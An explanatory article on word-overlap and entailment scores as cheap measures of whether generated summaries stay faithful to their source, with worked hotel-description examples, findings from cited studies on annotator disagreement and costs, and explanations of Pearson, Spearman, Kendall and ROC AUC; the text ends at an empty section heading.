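# Word overlap and entailment scores as measures of faithfulness in generated text

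## What is faithfulness, and why measure it with cheap scores?

Language models, programs that have learned from large amounts of text how to produce more of it, often write from an existing text, called the source. They may condense a news article into one line, turn a patient's notes into a hospital summary, or write a short advertisement from a hotel's description. The new text is faithful when the source supports every claim in it. Models often add details of their own or mix up those in the source, and researchers call the result hallucination.

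Finding such errors by hand means reading both texts closely, so researchers often use automatic scores instead. Two that are quick to compute are word overlap and entailment. Across published studies, their correlations with human judgment range from about zero to about 0.67, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

### Faithfulness and factuality

A claim is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not the source supports it. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article never mentions that the election was in 2016, so a summary that refers to "the 2016 London mayoral election" is factual on that point but unfaithful. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, imagine a passage which states that water has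 a smell. A summary that repeated this mistake would be faithful but false, and correcting it to say that water is odorless would make the summary unfaithful.

Researchers disagree about whether generated text may add true information that its source lacks. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions if they improve the summary, as a writer's knowledge of the game can improve a sports report. *TRUE* (2022), a comparison of 12 automatic metrics on 11 datasets, counts only what the source supports as faithful, because judgments about the real world depend on the judge's own knowledge and beliefs. This strict definition is easiest to defend in medicine, where a correct statement about a disease can still be wrong about the patient. *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record* (2024) treats significant outside knowledge as unfaithful, even when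 true, unless the patient's notes entail it. Word overlap and entailment scores suit the strict definition because they compare the output with a given text without looking anything up.

Terminology varies between papers. Many use "factual consistency" to mean faithfulness, and *TRUE* uses "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" interchangeably. *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, a survey by Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), also applies "faithfulness" to agreement with world knowledge when the task is open-ended, such as writing a news story from scratch. "Every claim" doesn't quite mean every phrase, either. *TRUE* leaves out opinions and small talk, and a study of hotel advertisements does not count "a local gem" as unfaithful.

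Unfaithful content can be an intrinsic error, which misrepresents the source, or an extrinsic error, which adds material from elsewhere. Li and colleagues illustrate both with a short passage saying that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and that scientists doubt a COVID-19 vaccine will be ready within the year. The sentence "a vaccine for Ebola is unlikely to be ready this year" is an intrinsic error, because it attaches the doubt to the wrong disease. "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine" is an extrinsic error, because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it, whether or not it is true. A score that counts shared words cannot expose the Ebola error, because every word of that sentence occurs in the passage. It has a better chance of catching the extrinsic error, because the passage never mentions "China".

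### How people judge faithfulness

The simplest human label is yes or no. Under the guidelines in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), annotators mark a summary sentence "Present" if at least one source article supports its information, even if the wording differs. Other studies use a rating scale. *Complex Claim Verification with Evidence Retrieved in the Wild* (2023) uses four levels, from "Faithful" through minor and major errors to "Completely Wrong", and averages the ratings.

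Annotators can also mark the suspect words. In *FaithBench*, they labelled each highlighted span "unwanted", "benign" (an addition that readers would accept) or "questionable" (people may differ), and the summary took the worst label among its spans. Labels can also be proportions. *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization* (2023) uses the fraction of a sentence's elements that annotators marked as incorrect, missing or absent from the notes. For the hotel texts, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) uses the percentage of annotators who saw an error, with 19 to 22 people judging each text. Its manual analysis suggested that annotators agreed more on blatant errors than on subtle ones, so the percentage roughly measures how noticeable an error is.

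These labels do not measure quite the same thing, and researchers lose much information when they pool them. *TRUE* converts the labels in all 11 datasets to yes or no. In one of them, SummEval, experts rated summaries from 1 to 5. *TRUE* counts a summary as faithful only if every expert gave it a 5, so it puts a summary rated 4 in the same class as one rated 1.

Annotators also may not apply the strict definition, under which one unsupported claim makes the whole text unfaithful. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) used a language model to split about 10,000 human-labelled summary sentences from two datasets into small claims, about five per sentence. Five LLM judges (large language models prompted to rate another model's output) then checked every claim against the source. For all five judges and in both datasets, the human labels followed the average of a sentence's verdicts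 more closely than the worst one. For example, annotators labelled one sentence faithful even though it described a resolution as passing with unanimous support, where the source has only "the ayes have it".

The significance of this pattern is less clear, because noisy judges could produce part of it. A single mistaken verdict can spoil the worst-case figure but barely moves the average. When Zhang and colleagues inspected 20 sentences that all five judges had faulted but humans had passed, they confirmed a real error in nine. Their results for whole summaries are less consistent. The average outperformed the worst-case figure for all five judges in two of four collections, and one of those two, HaluEval, contains no human verdicts. Its makers assumed the existing reference summaries were faithful and had ChatGPT write the unfaithful ones. Still, the nine confirmed errors show that text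 humans label "faithful" can contain mistakes.

### Why annotators disagree, and what it costs

Some disagreement about faithfulness comes from the definition itself. One golf article reports that Jack Nicklaus first wore a green jacket in 1963 and later collected his sixth. A model's summary says he won the Masters Tournament six times. Readers who know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket will consider that sentence fully supported, but other readers will not. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) puts such cases in a separate category, which made up about 9% of 2,044 summary sentences. For GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, 16% of sentences were doubtful and about 6% were clearly unfaithful, so a judgment of its faithfulness depends more on how doubtful cases are counted than on its clear errors.

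Ambiguous wording also causes problems, though Ding and colleagues found it in fewer than 1% of sentences. In their example, a jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and the reader has to decide whose airspace is meant. In *Complex Claim Verification*, many disagreements were about how serious an error was. Schmidtová and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about whether a "pool" was for swimming or for billiards, and about whether 10 km is close.

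Human ratings are also inconsistent. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021) asked 43 online workers to repeat their ratings after a week. On a five-point scale, a worker's rating of the same summary changed by 0.92 points on average. Agreement between workers, on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.04 for summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.22 for summaries of BBC articles. Asking workers to pick the best and worst of four summaries raised agreement on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries to 0.16, which is still low.

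Experts do better, but only after discussing their labels. Half of the annotators for *FaithBench* had published on hallucination at major conferences. The annotators labelled summaries that Bao and colleagues chose because automatic detectors disagreed about them. When they worked alone in the first round, their agreement could be as low as 0. After discussion it reached about 0.75 for the clear classes, and 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate class.

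Published labels have these problems too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) used LLM judges to flag suspicious items among 1,749 examples from existing benchmarks. Researchers then read 344 of them and judged 159 ambiguous and 117 mislabelled. Even if every unread item was sound, about 16% of the whole set was ambiguous or mislabelled. Where a label is wrong, any score tested against it will look worse than it is.

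Paying human annotators is a modest expense for a single study, but it adds up quickly for anyone who has to test every new version of a model. Tang and colleagues paid $5 for a block of 20 summaries, which took a worker about 20 minutes, and used three workers per block. That comes to 75 cents a summary, and agreement was still poor, as just described. Schmidtová and colleagues spent almost £800, including pilots, on having 124 crowd workers mark errors in 496 hotel texts. They ran three pilot studies and paid bonuses for passing attention checks, but only 33% of the workers passed both checks. When the company's own specialists checked 60 of the marked spans, they found no error in 32 of them.

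Ding and colleagues found that annotators spent longer locating the evidence in the source than on any other part of the task, and built a tool that highlights likely passages. Bao and colleagues also built such a tool, because recent models rephrase so freely that searching for the exact words often finds nothing. The hotel workers seem to have marked details as errors when they could not quickly find them in a long description.

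### Cheap scores as proxies

Scoring a text automatically costs almost nothing and gives the same result every time. According to *TRUE*, developers could use a reliable score to test new versions of a model faster, filter out bad outputs and improve training data.

Such a score is a proxy, a quantity measured in place of another because the two tend to rise and fall together. A proxy does not have to resemble what it stands for. *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality* (2020) gives an example. Several standard metrics correlated above 0.8 with human judgments of summarization systems, yet they seem mostly to have measured whether two summaries discussed the same topics, and hardly whether they contained the same information. On one of the test sets, a simplified score that captured little or no information did nearly as well as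 a standard one. That score would have been useful for ranking those systems, but it could mislead on other texts, where topic and quality may no longer go together.

Word-overlap scores measure how many of the output's words also occur in the source. The simplest, coverage, is the fraction that do. The rationale is that invented content usually contains words that the source lacks.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another. An entailment score is an NLI model's estimate of the probability that the source entails the output.

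Overlap is more obviously a proxy for faithfulness than entailment is. A good paraphrase lowers it without introducing an error, and the false Ebola sentence still gets the maximum score. *Extractive is not Faithful* (2022) documents that even whole sentences copied from the source can misrepresent it when reordered, for instance when a pronoun ends up referring to the wrong person. Entailment is close to the definition of faithfulness, but the score comes from a trained model that can be wrong, so it is also a proxy. Neither score measures whether a summary is good. As Maynez and colleagues point out, a document always entails its own first sentence, so a system that simply copied that sentence would always pass.

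### Comparing with the source or with a reference

Before researchers used overlap scores to measure faithfulness, they used them to compare a summarizer's output with a reference, a summary that a person wrote for the same article. They usually make this comparison with ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and phrases. An output gets a higher ROUGE score the more it resembles the reference, and the calculation doesn't use the source article.

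The reference can itself be unfaithful. *FEQA* (2020) includes one that gives a politician's first name, Leanne, and her position as leader of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, neither of which is in the article. A summary that kept to the article would lose points for leaving these out. In the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues annotated, 76.9% of the human-written references contained something the article did not support. The reference for the Goldsmith article adds the year 2016, so a model that wrote that a nonexistent "Zac Goldwin" was seeking to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 election got credit for the year.

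Many reports that overlap fails as a measure of faithfulness concern overlap with a reference rather than with the source. A typical example is the survey *Summarizing Speech* (2025), which reports that overlap metrics struggle to evaluate faithfulness to the input, citing Maynez and colleagues among others, and soon afterwards notes that these metrics do not use the source speech or its transcript. Readers also can't tell from a metric's name which comparison a study made. *TRUE* runs ROUGE and similar metrics with the source in place of the reference, so its results do apply to overlap with the source.

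Maynez and colleagues found that entailment tracked human judgments of faithfulness better than ROUGE did. But they computed entailment against the article and ROUGE against the reference, so the scores differed in both method and comparison text. Their result doesn't show how well word overlap with the article would have done.

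## How are word-overlap and entailment scores computed?

Word-overlap and entailment scores both take the source and the output and return a number. A two-sentence hotel description is enough to show how they work and where they go wrong:

"The hotel has an indoor pool. The beach is 2 km away."

Suppose a model wrote four outputs from it:

- A: "The hotel has an indoor pool"
- B: "The beach has an indoor pool"
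- C: "Guests can swim inside"
- D: "The hotel has a rooftop pool"

A and C are faithful. C depends on the pool being for swimming and open to guests, but most readers would assume both. B is unfaithful because it moves the pool to the beach, and D is unfaithful because the source doesn't mention a rooftop pool.

### Coverage and density

Coverage is the share of the output's words that occur in the source, ignoring capitals and punctuation. All six words of A occur in the source, so its coverage is 1. B also scores 1, although it is unfaithful. Four of D's six words match, all except "a" and "rooftop", so it scores 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67. C has no matching words and scores 0.

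The same quantity has another name in question answering, where a model often writes its answer from a passage retrieved by a search system. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) calls it K-Precision, where K stands for "knowledge".

In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) defined coverage to describe how heavily newspaper summaries borrow from their articles, not to find errors. But they noticed that a summary can reuse an article's words in a new order and convey something the article does not, so they added density, which is higher when the copied runs of words are longer. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) later used both measures as simple baselines to compare with trained faithfulness metrics.

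Density requires cutting the output into copied fragments. Starting from the output's first word, a program finds the longest run of words that also appears unbroken in the source. It then starts again from the next word after that run, and skips any word that has no match. In B, "the" could match the start of "The hotel", but "the beach" is a longer match, so the program keeps that. The next fragment is "has an indoor pool". The two formulas are:

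coverage = sum of the fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the output

density = sum of the squared fragment lengths ÷ number of words in the output

B's density is therefore (2² + 4²) ÷ 6 = 3.33. A is a single fragment of six words, so its density is 6² ÷ 6 = 6. D has the fragments "the hotel has" and "pool", so its density is (3² + 1²) ÷ 6 = 1.67. C again scores 0.

Because of the squares, each word counts for the length of the fragment it belongs to. Density is the average of these lengths, with unmatched words counting as zero. It has no fixed maximum, so a copied sentence of 30 words scores 30 while A scores only 6, although both are perfect copies. Two outputs may therefore differ in density only because they differ in length.

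### ROUGE and BLEU against the source

ROUGE and BLEU, a score from machine translation, count matching n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. With the source in the reference's place, the formulas for ROUGE-n are:

precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the output

recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the source

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

ROUGE-1 precision is almost the same as coverage, except that it counts a repeated word only as many times as the word occurs in the source. The output "pool pool pool" would have a coverage of 1 but a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.33. ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. All of B's five pairs except "beach has" occur in the source, so B scores 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For B, this is "the … has an indoor pool", five of its six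 words, so the precision is 0.83.

BLEU combines the precisions for runs of one, two, three and four words, here p₁ to p₄:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

For B, the four precisions are 1, 4/5, 2/4 and 1/3, which give a score of 0.60 before the penalty. D shares no run of four words with the source, so its four-word precision is zero. This makes the whole score zero, unless the software replaces zeros with a small number.

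The brevity penalty is e^(1 − source length ÷ output length) when the output is shorter than the source. It stops translation systems from scoring well by translating only the easy words, but it doesn't suit summaries, which are supposed to be shorter than their sources. It would cut A's score from 1 to 0.37, and it would reduce the score of a 20-word advertisement for a hotel with a 200-word description to about a ten-thousandth of its original value. Schmidtová and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of their hotel study. They also used the harmonic mean of the four precisions instead of the usual geometric mean, which would give B 0.55 instead of 0.60. Studies that report "BLEU against the source" may therefore have calculated it differently.

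| Output | Faithful? | Coverage | Density | ROUGE-2 precision | ROUGE-L precision | BLEU without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | no | 1 | 3.33 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| C | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | no | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0 |

The scores that account for word order rank A above B, which coverage cannot do. But the unfaithful B scores higher than the faithful C on every measure, so no cut-off can separate the two faithful outputs from the two unfaithful ones.

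On real summaries, ROUGE can be much better at separating faithful from unfaithful text when it compares a summary with the source instead of a reference. *Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries* (Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez, 2024) tests both comparisons on a large collection of news summaries with human labels. It reports balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faithful summaries classified correctly and the share of unfaithful ones classified correctly, so guessing gets 0.5. ROUGE-1 scored 0.49 against references and 0.64 against the articles, while ROUGE-2 scored 0.32 and 0.71.

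### Precision, recall and their swapped names

Precision suits the task better than recall does, because a faithful output doesn't have to repeat everything in the source. A has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.5 because it leaves out the beach, and its F1 is 0.67. If the hotel's description were 600 words long, A's recall would be 0.01 and its F1 about 0.02, although A would be just as faithful.

In the question-answering study, the correlation with human judgments of faithfulness depended heavily on which overlap score was used. Across 544 answers, it was 0.50 for K-Precision, −0.14 for recall computed from the same answers and passages, and −0.10 for F1. Someone who tested only F1 could have concluded that word overlap was useless for this task.

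The names "precision" and "recall" are unreliable because they depend on which text is entered as the reference. ROUGE software defines "recall" as the share of the reference's words that occur in the other text. If a researcher enters the output as the reference, "recall" is the share of the output's words found in the source, which is coverage. This seems to have happened in the hotel study. Its ROUGE-1 "recall" had a correlation of 0.58 with human judgments, close to the 0.63 for coverage, whereas its ROUGE-1 "precision" had a correlation of only 0.34. If the labels were correct, these results would mean that an advertisement is more faithful when it repeats more of the hotel's description.

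The raw values usually show whether recall and coverage have been swapped. When a short output comes from a long source, recall has to be low because the output has too few words to match most of the source. A reported "recall" close to 1 is therefore almost certainly coverage.

### Which words to count

Researchers can compare words as they stand or reduce them to lemmas, their dictionary forms, so that "pools" matches "pool". Using lemmas helps with harmless rewording, but it also makes "had" match "has", so "The hotel had an indoor pool" would get a perfect score despite suggesting that the pool is gone. For the hotel advertisements, the choice barely changed the correlation, which was 0.63 with word forms and 0.62 with lemmas.

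Stop words, such as "the" and "has", occur in almost any long source, so they generally raise coverage. "The hotel has an outdoor pool" has a coverage of 0.83. Without stop words, only "hotel", "outdoor" and "pool" are left, and coverage falls to 0.67 because the error lowers the score more when there are fewer words. D has a coverage of 0.67 with or without stop words, because its "a" already counts as unmatched when the source contains only "an".

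Ignoring words that seem uninformative can also make a score worse. An answer often repeats words from the user's question, and these may match the passage without showing that the answer is right. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* includes a version of K-Precision that ignores these words, but its correlation with human judgment was 0.44, compared with 0.50 for regular K-Precision.

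Word overlap can also be computed for only one part of speech. Schmidtová and colleagues found correlations of 0.55 for adjectives, 0.41 for nouns and 0.18 for verbs, all below the 0.63 for all words together. The correlation for named entities, such as people and places, was 0.05. One likely reason for the lower correlations is that short texts contain few words of each kind. C has no adjectives, so its adjective overlap is 0 ÷ 0 and the program has to fill in an arbitrary value. D's noun overlap is 1 if the software that labels parts of speech treats "rooftop" as an adjective, and 0.67 if it treats it as a noun.

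### The entailment score

The two texts that an NLI model compares are the premise and the hypothesis, and the question is whether the first entails the second. To measure faithfulness, researchers enter the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. The model computes a raw score for each of the three labels, here s_E for entailment, s_N for neutral and s_C for contradiction. A function called softmax then turns these into three positive numbers that add up to 1. The entailment score is the first of them:

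p(entailment) = e^(s_E) ÷ (e^(s_E) + e^(s_N) + e^(s_C))

The correct labels for the four outputs are entailment for A and C and neutral for B and D. The source doesn't rule out B or D, because a beach could have an indoor pool and the hotel could have a second pool on its roof. A perfect NLI model would assign these labels and so separate A and C from B and D, which no overlap score can do. Real models may fail on the same cases as overlap scores, since Durmus and colleagues found that entailment-based metrics tracked copying more closely than human judgment.

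Direction matters here as much as it does for precision and recall. With A as the premise and the source as the hypothesis, the correct label is neutral, because nothing in A supports the claim about the beach. The same is true of B, C and D, so even a perfect model would give all four outputs the same label. It is easy to swap the texts by mistake because models differ in the order they expect. The model built by Schuster, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Stretching Sentence-pair NLI Models to Reason over Long Documents and Clusters*, takes the hypothesis first, while many others take the premise first. Software will usually accept the wrong order without an error message.

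### Which probability to use

Most researchers use the entailment probability alone. This matches the strict definition of faithfulness, whereas checking only for contradictions would count B and D as faithful.

*With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (Steen, Opitz and colleagues, 2023) subtracts the contradiction probability from the entailment probability, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Ideally, A and C would score 1, B and D would score 0, and "The hotel has no pool" would score −1. With the entailment probability alone, the last three would all score 0.

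Separating neutral from contradiction is useful when human annotators accept some unsupported statements. In one of the dialogues that Steen and colleagues used, the source compares American pancakes with Scotch ones. The reply makes the same comparison but adds "i love american pancakes", and the annotators labelled it faithful. An NLI model should classify the reply as neutral, because the source doesn't support the personal remark. About 2,700 faithful outputs in their data had an entailment score near 0. The model classified almost all of these as neutral, whereas nearly everything it classified as a contradiction was unfaithful.

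Subtracting the contradiction probability helped them mostly on dialogue. They measured ROC AUC, the chance that a random faithful output scores above a random unfaithful one. The subtraction raised it by 9.1 and 6.5 percentage points on two dialogue datasets, but lowered it by 1.1 on a third. On five sets of news summaries, the changes ranged from −0.8 to +1.2 points. *SummaC* (Laban, Schnabel and colleagues, 2021), a study of NLI scores for news summaries, also reports little effect from adding contradiction, with changes between −0.4 and +1.0 points of balanced accuracy, depending on the NLI model. For news summaries, the entailment probability alone is probably enough.

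### Why scores bunch near 0 and 1

Entailment scores tend to be close to 0 or 1. If the raw score for entailment is 3 points higher than the scores for both other labels, softmax gives it a probability of 0.91, and a lead of 6 points gives 0.995. Training favors large leads because the loss keeps falling as the model puts more probability on the correct label.

An extreme score doesn't reliably indicate certainty. Schuster and colleagues warn against reading these scores as probabilities, especially for texts unlike the training data. A score of 0.95, for example, doesn't mean that 95% of such outputs are faithful.

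Scores bunched near 0 and 1 are also a poor match for graded human labels, such as the percentages in the hotel study. If most advertisements score above 0.99 or below 0.01, their ranking depends on tiny differences that may be meaningless.

Schmidtová and colleagues found that their older NLI models gave entailment scores that were nearly all close to 0 or 1. The scores from two of these models correlated with human judgment at only 0.07 and 0.08. Besides bunching their scores, these models must have put many texts at the wrong end, because a model that scored faithful texts near 1 and unfaithful ones near 0 would still have had a high correlation.

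Averaging the results of several runs, each with random parts of the model switched off, can make the scores less extreme. Steen and colleagues did this with 15 runs per output, which raised their average ROC AUC by 0.8 points.

### Long sources and sentence splitting

NLI models learn mostly from short texts. In the five training datasets that Schuster and colleagues used, the average premise was 17 to 80 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The news articles in the SummaC collection average 679 tokens. Their summaries average 63 tokens, compared with 10 to 18 for the average training hypothesis.

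Many entailment models have a fixed input limit, typically 512 tokens, and the software cuts off anything beyond it. This would truncate about 46% of the articles in the collection that Ye and colleagues used. If a summary takes a fact from the missing part, the model cannot find support for it, so the summary looks unfaithful.

When the hypothesis was short, the model from Schuster and colleagues still worked well on premises much longer than those it was trained on, and its accuracy fell sharply only near the length limit. It did worse on long hypotheses, probably because they contain several claims. Laban and colleagues describe a model that gave a three-sentence summary an entailment score of 0.91, although the source didn't support the summary's last sentence.

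Their solution was to split both texts:

1. Split the source and the output into sentences.
2. Run the NLI model on every pair of a source sentence and an output sentence.
3. For each output sentence, keep the highest entailment score, which belongs to the source sentence that supports it best.
4. Average these scores over the output.

For the same summary, the highest scores for each of the three sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and 0.04. Their average is 0.67, and the score of 0.04 identifies the unsupported sentence.

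Averaging is questionable under the strict definition, because one unsupported sentence in a ten-sentence summary would lower the average only to about 0.9. Taking the lowest score instead would fail that summary, but one mistake by the model would also fail a good summary. Schuster and colleagues compared the two methods on six sets of summaries. The lowest score did better on four, but its overall advantage was only 0.2 points. Human labels may favour the average anyway, because Zhang, Feng and Zhou observed that annotators average too.

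Keeping only the highest score for each sentence becomes less reliable as the source gets longer. If a model wrongly reports entailment for 1 in 100 unrelated pairs, and its mistakes are independent, an invented sentence checked against 50 source sentences has about a 40% chance of being marked as entailed by at least one of them. Laban and colleagues therefore built a second version that uses all of a sentence's scores. It sorts them into 50 equal ranges, counts how many fall into each, and combines the counts using weights learned from 10,000 artificial examples.

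How much splitting helps depends on the NLI model. With a model trained on one standard dataset, splitting both texts raised balanced accuracy from 56% to 70%. With a model also trained on VitaminC, a dataset built from small Wikipedia edits, accuracy stayed at 72.1%. Splitting only the summary raised the second model's accuracy slightly, to 73.1%. Splitting only the article lowered it to 68.4%, because a single source sentence then has to support the entire summary.

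### Facts spread over several sentences

Splitting the source fails when a claim depends on more than one sentence. "The beach is 2 km from the hotel" is faithful to the example source, but neither source sentence entails it alone. The first doesn't mention the beach, and the second doesn't specify what the beach is 2 km from. A perfect NLI model would label both pairs neutral, and the output would score near 0. Pronouns cause the same problem. If the description continued with "It opens at 8", that sentence alone wouldn't support a claim about the pool's opening time.

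Splitting the article into larger pieces partly solves this problem. When Laban and colleagues split summaries into sentences and articles into blocks of two sentences, balanced accuracy was 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points higher than with single article sentences. But their blocks don't overlap, so a fact that spans the second and third sentences is still split between two blocks. Overlapping blocks would fix this, and Schuster and colleagues suggest them for future work.

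Schuster and colleagues used a second pass. After scoring each source sentence separately, their program joins the sentences with the highest entailment and contradiction scores into a short premise and runs the model again. On legal contracts, which average 80 sentences, this raised their accuracy measure from 0.42 to 0.53. But a sentence only reaches the second pass if it scores high enough on its own, and "The beach is 2 km away" might not.

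It isn't clear how often this problem occurs. Schuster and colleagues didn't notice it in their own data, where most sentences made sense alone. The small gain from two-sentence blocks also suggests that it is uncommon in news summaries, or at least that adding neighbouring sentences rarely solves it. It should matter more for tasks that require combining facts from different parts of a document.

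### Running costs

Coverage requires only a list of the source's words and negligible computation. Finding lemmas, parts of speech and named entities also requires a language-processing tool, but these tools are fast. An entailment score requires a neural network, which usually runs on a graphics processor.

Laban and colleagues timed several methods on one such processor, using articles that averaged 33 sentences. A method that checks whether the summary's named entities appear in the article processed 55,900 documents per minute. An NLI model that takes the whole article as a single input processed 6,200, and the version that scores all sentence pairs processed 435.

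The last figure is low because the model has to run on every pair of article and summary sentences. With 33 sentences in the article and three in the summary, it runs 99 times instead of once. This is only about 14 times slower, because short inputs take much less computation than long ones and the computer can process many at once. In a standard model, the computation for one run grows roughly with the square of the input's length, so splitting a very long source into sentences can save time.

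Ye and colleagues measured similar speeds on different hardware. Scoring 1,000 examples took 207 seconds with sentence pairs and 67 seconds with a similarity score that processes each sentence once. A metric that generates questions about the text and compares the answers took 1,914 seconds.

Steen and colleagues compared their NLI model, which has about 350 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), with one that has 11 billion. With only one run per output, the smaller model had a slightly higher average ROC AUC, 82.7 against 81.5. Averaging over 15 runs raised its average to 83.2 but took up to 15 times as much computation.

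These differences in speed hardly matter for a typical evaluation, since even the sentence-pair method would score 1,000 summaries in two or three minutes at the speed Laban and colleagues measured. They matter more for filtering a million training examples. At the same speeds, that would take about 18 minutes with entity matching, under three hours with whole-document NLI and 38 hours with sentence pairs.

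## How do researchers test whether a score tracks human judgment?

To test a score, researchers compute it for outputs that people have already labelled and measure how well the scores agree with the labels. Even a metric that separated faithful from unfaithful outputs perfectly could get a Spearman correlation of only 0.52 on one dataset in the *TRUE* collection and 0.87 on another. Some of the spread in published correlations therefore comes from differences between the tests rather than between the scores.

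### Three kinds of correlation

Suppose a metric has scored six outputs, and a group of annotators has judged whether each is faithful:

| Output | Metric score | Share of annotators who judged it faithful | Metric rank | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.4 | 6 | 5 |

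Pearson correlation measures how close the six points lie to a straight line. With x for the metric score, y for the human score, and x̄ and ȳ for their averages, the formula is:

Pearson = sum of (x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √(sum of (x − x̄)² × sum of (y − ȳ)²)

This gives 0.86. Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. If no two outputs have the same rank, there is a shortcut, where d is the difference between an output's two ranks and n is the number of outputs:

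Spearman = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

All six differences are 1, so Spearman is 1 − 36 ÷ 210 = 0.83.

Kendall correlation compares the outputs in pairs. The metric and the annotators agree on the order of 12 of the 15 pairs and disagree on three (1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6), so the Kendall correlation is (12 − 3) ÷ 15 = 0.60. This is much lower than the Spearman correlation of 0.83 for the same rankings, so a Kendall correlation from one study is not comparable with a Spearman correlation from another.

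Spearman and Kendall depend only on the order of the scores, whereas Pearson also depends on the distances between them. If an NLI model put the six outputs in the same order but scored them 0.999, 0.998, 0.99, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.001, Pearson would fall from 0.86 to 0.73, while the other two would stay the same. Pearson is also sensitive to extreme values. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023), a study of translation metrics, gives an example in which adding one extreme point raises Pearson to 0.99 but Kendall only to 0.82. Density could easily cause this problem because it has no maximum.

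The choice of correlation can change which metric ranks higher. In *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) tested seven metrics on whether a cited web page supports a statement. An NLI model called AutoAIS had the highest Pearson correlation (0.604), with a Spearman correlation of 0.407 and a Kendall correlation of 0.297. The trained version of SummaC had a lower Pearson correlation (0.565) but higher Spearman (0.444) and Kendall (0.342) correlations.

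### ROC AUC

Many datasets have only yes/no labels. If an output counts as faithful when at least half of the annotators accepted it, outputs 1 to 4 are faithful and 5 and 6 are not. ROC AUC is the share of all pairs of one faithful and one unfaithful output in which the faithful one scores higher, counting ties as half. Here the faithful output scores higher in all 4 × 2 = 8 pairs, so the AUC is 1, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

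For each possible cut-off score, a researcher plots the share of faithful outputs that score above it against the share of unfaithful outputs that do. AUC is the area under the resulting curve, so it summarizes the metric's performance across all cut-offs.

AUC still depends on the cut-off applied to the human labels, even when the metric and the annotations stay the same. If at least 65% of annotators must accept an output for it to count as faithful, output 3 becomes unfaithful. It scores above output 4, which is still faithful, so one of the nine pairs is now ranked wrongly and AUC is 0.89. If every annotator must accept it, only output 2 is faithful, and AUC falls to 0.80 because output 1 has a higher score.

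### Ties

Ties are common in faithfulness data. Every output made up entirely of words from the source has a coverage of 1, and yes/no labels sort all the outputs into just two groups. Spearman gives tied outputs the average of the ranks they would occupy. Kendall's usual version for ties, called τ_b, is:

τ_b = (C − D) ÷ √((C + D + H) × (C + D + M))

C is the number of pairs that the metric and the annotators rank in the same order, and D is the number they rank in opposite orders. H is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores, and M is the number tied only in the metric's scores.

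Deutsch and colleagues show that two metrics can have similar τ_b values even when one gets many more pairs wrong. In their example, the human scores for six outputs are 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. The first metric gives the first four outputs the same score but reverses the order of the last two, so it gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. The second scores the outputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which separates four outputs that the annotators rated equally and gets six pairs wrong. Their τ_b values are 0.78 and 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues prefer to report the share of correct pairs, including correctly predicted ties, which is 0.93 for the first metric and 0.60 for the second.

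This measure makes sense only if a tie means that the outputs are equally good. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, point out that ties on a coarse scale, such as ratings from 1 to 5, may not be so reliable. In the hotel study, two advertisements with the same 60% acceptance rate among annotators could contain quite different errors.

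When all the scores in a group are equal, the correlation is undefined because the formula divides by zero. Software often leaves such groups out of the average, which can distort a comparison. In *Ties Matter*, a metric that often produces ties had an average correlation of 0.281 over 773 groups and appeared to beat a competitor that averaged 0.270 over 1,133 groups. On the same 773 groups, the competitor averaged 0.296.

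### The ceiling on yes/no labels

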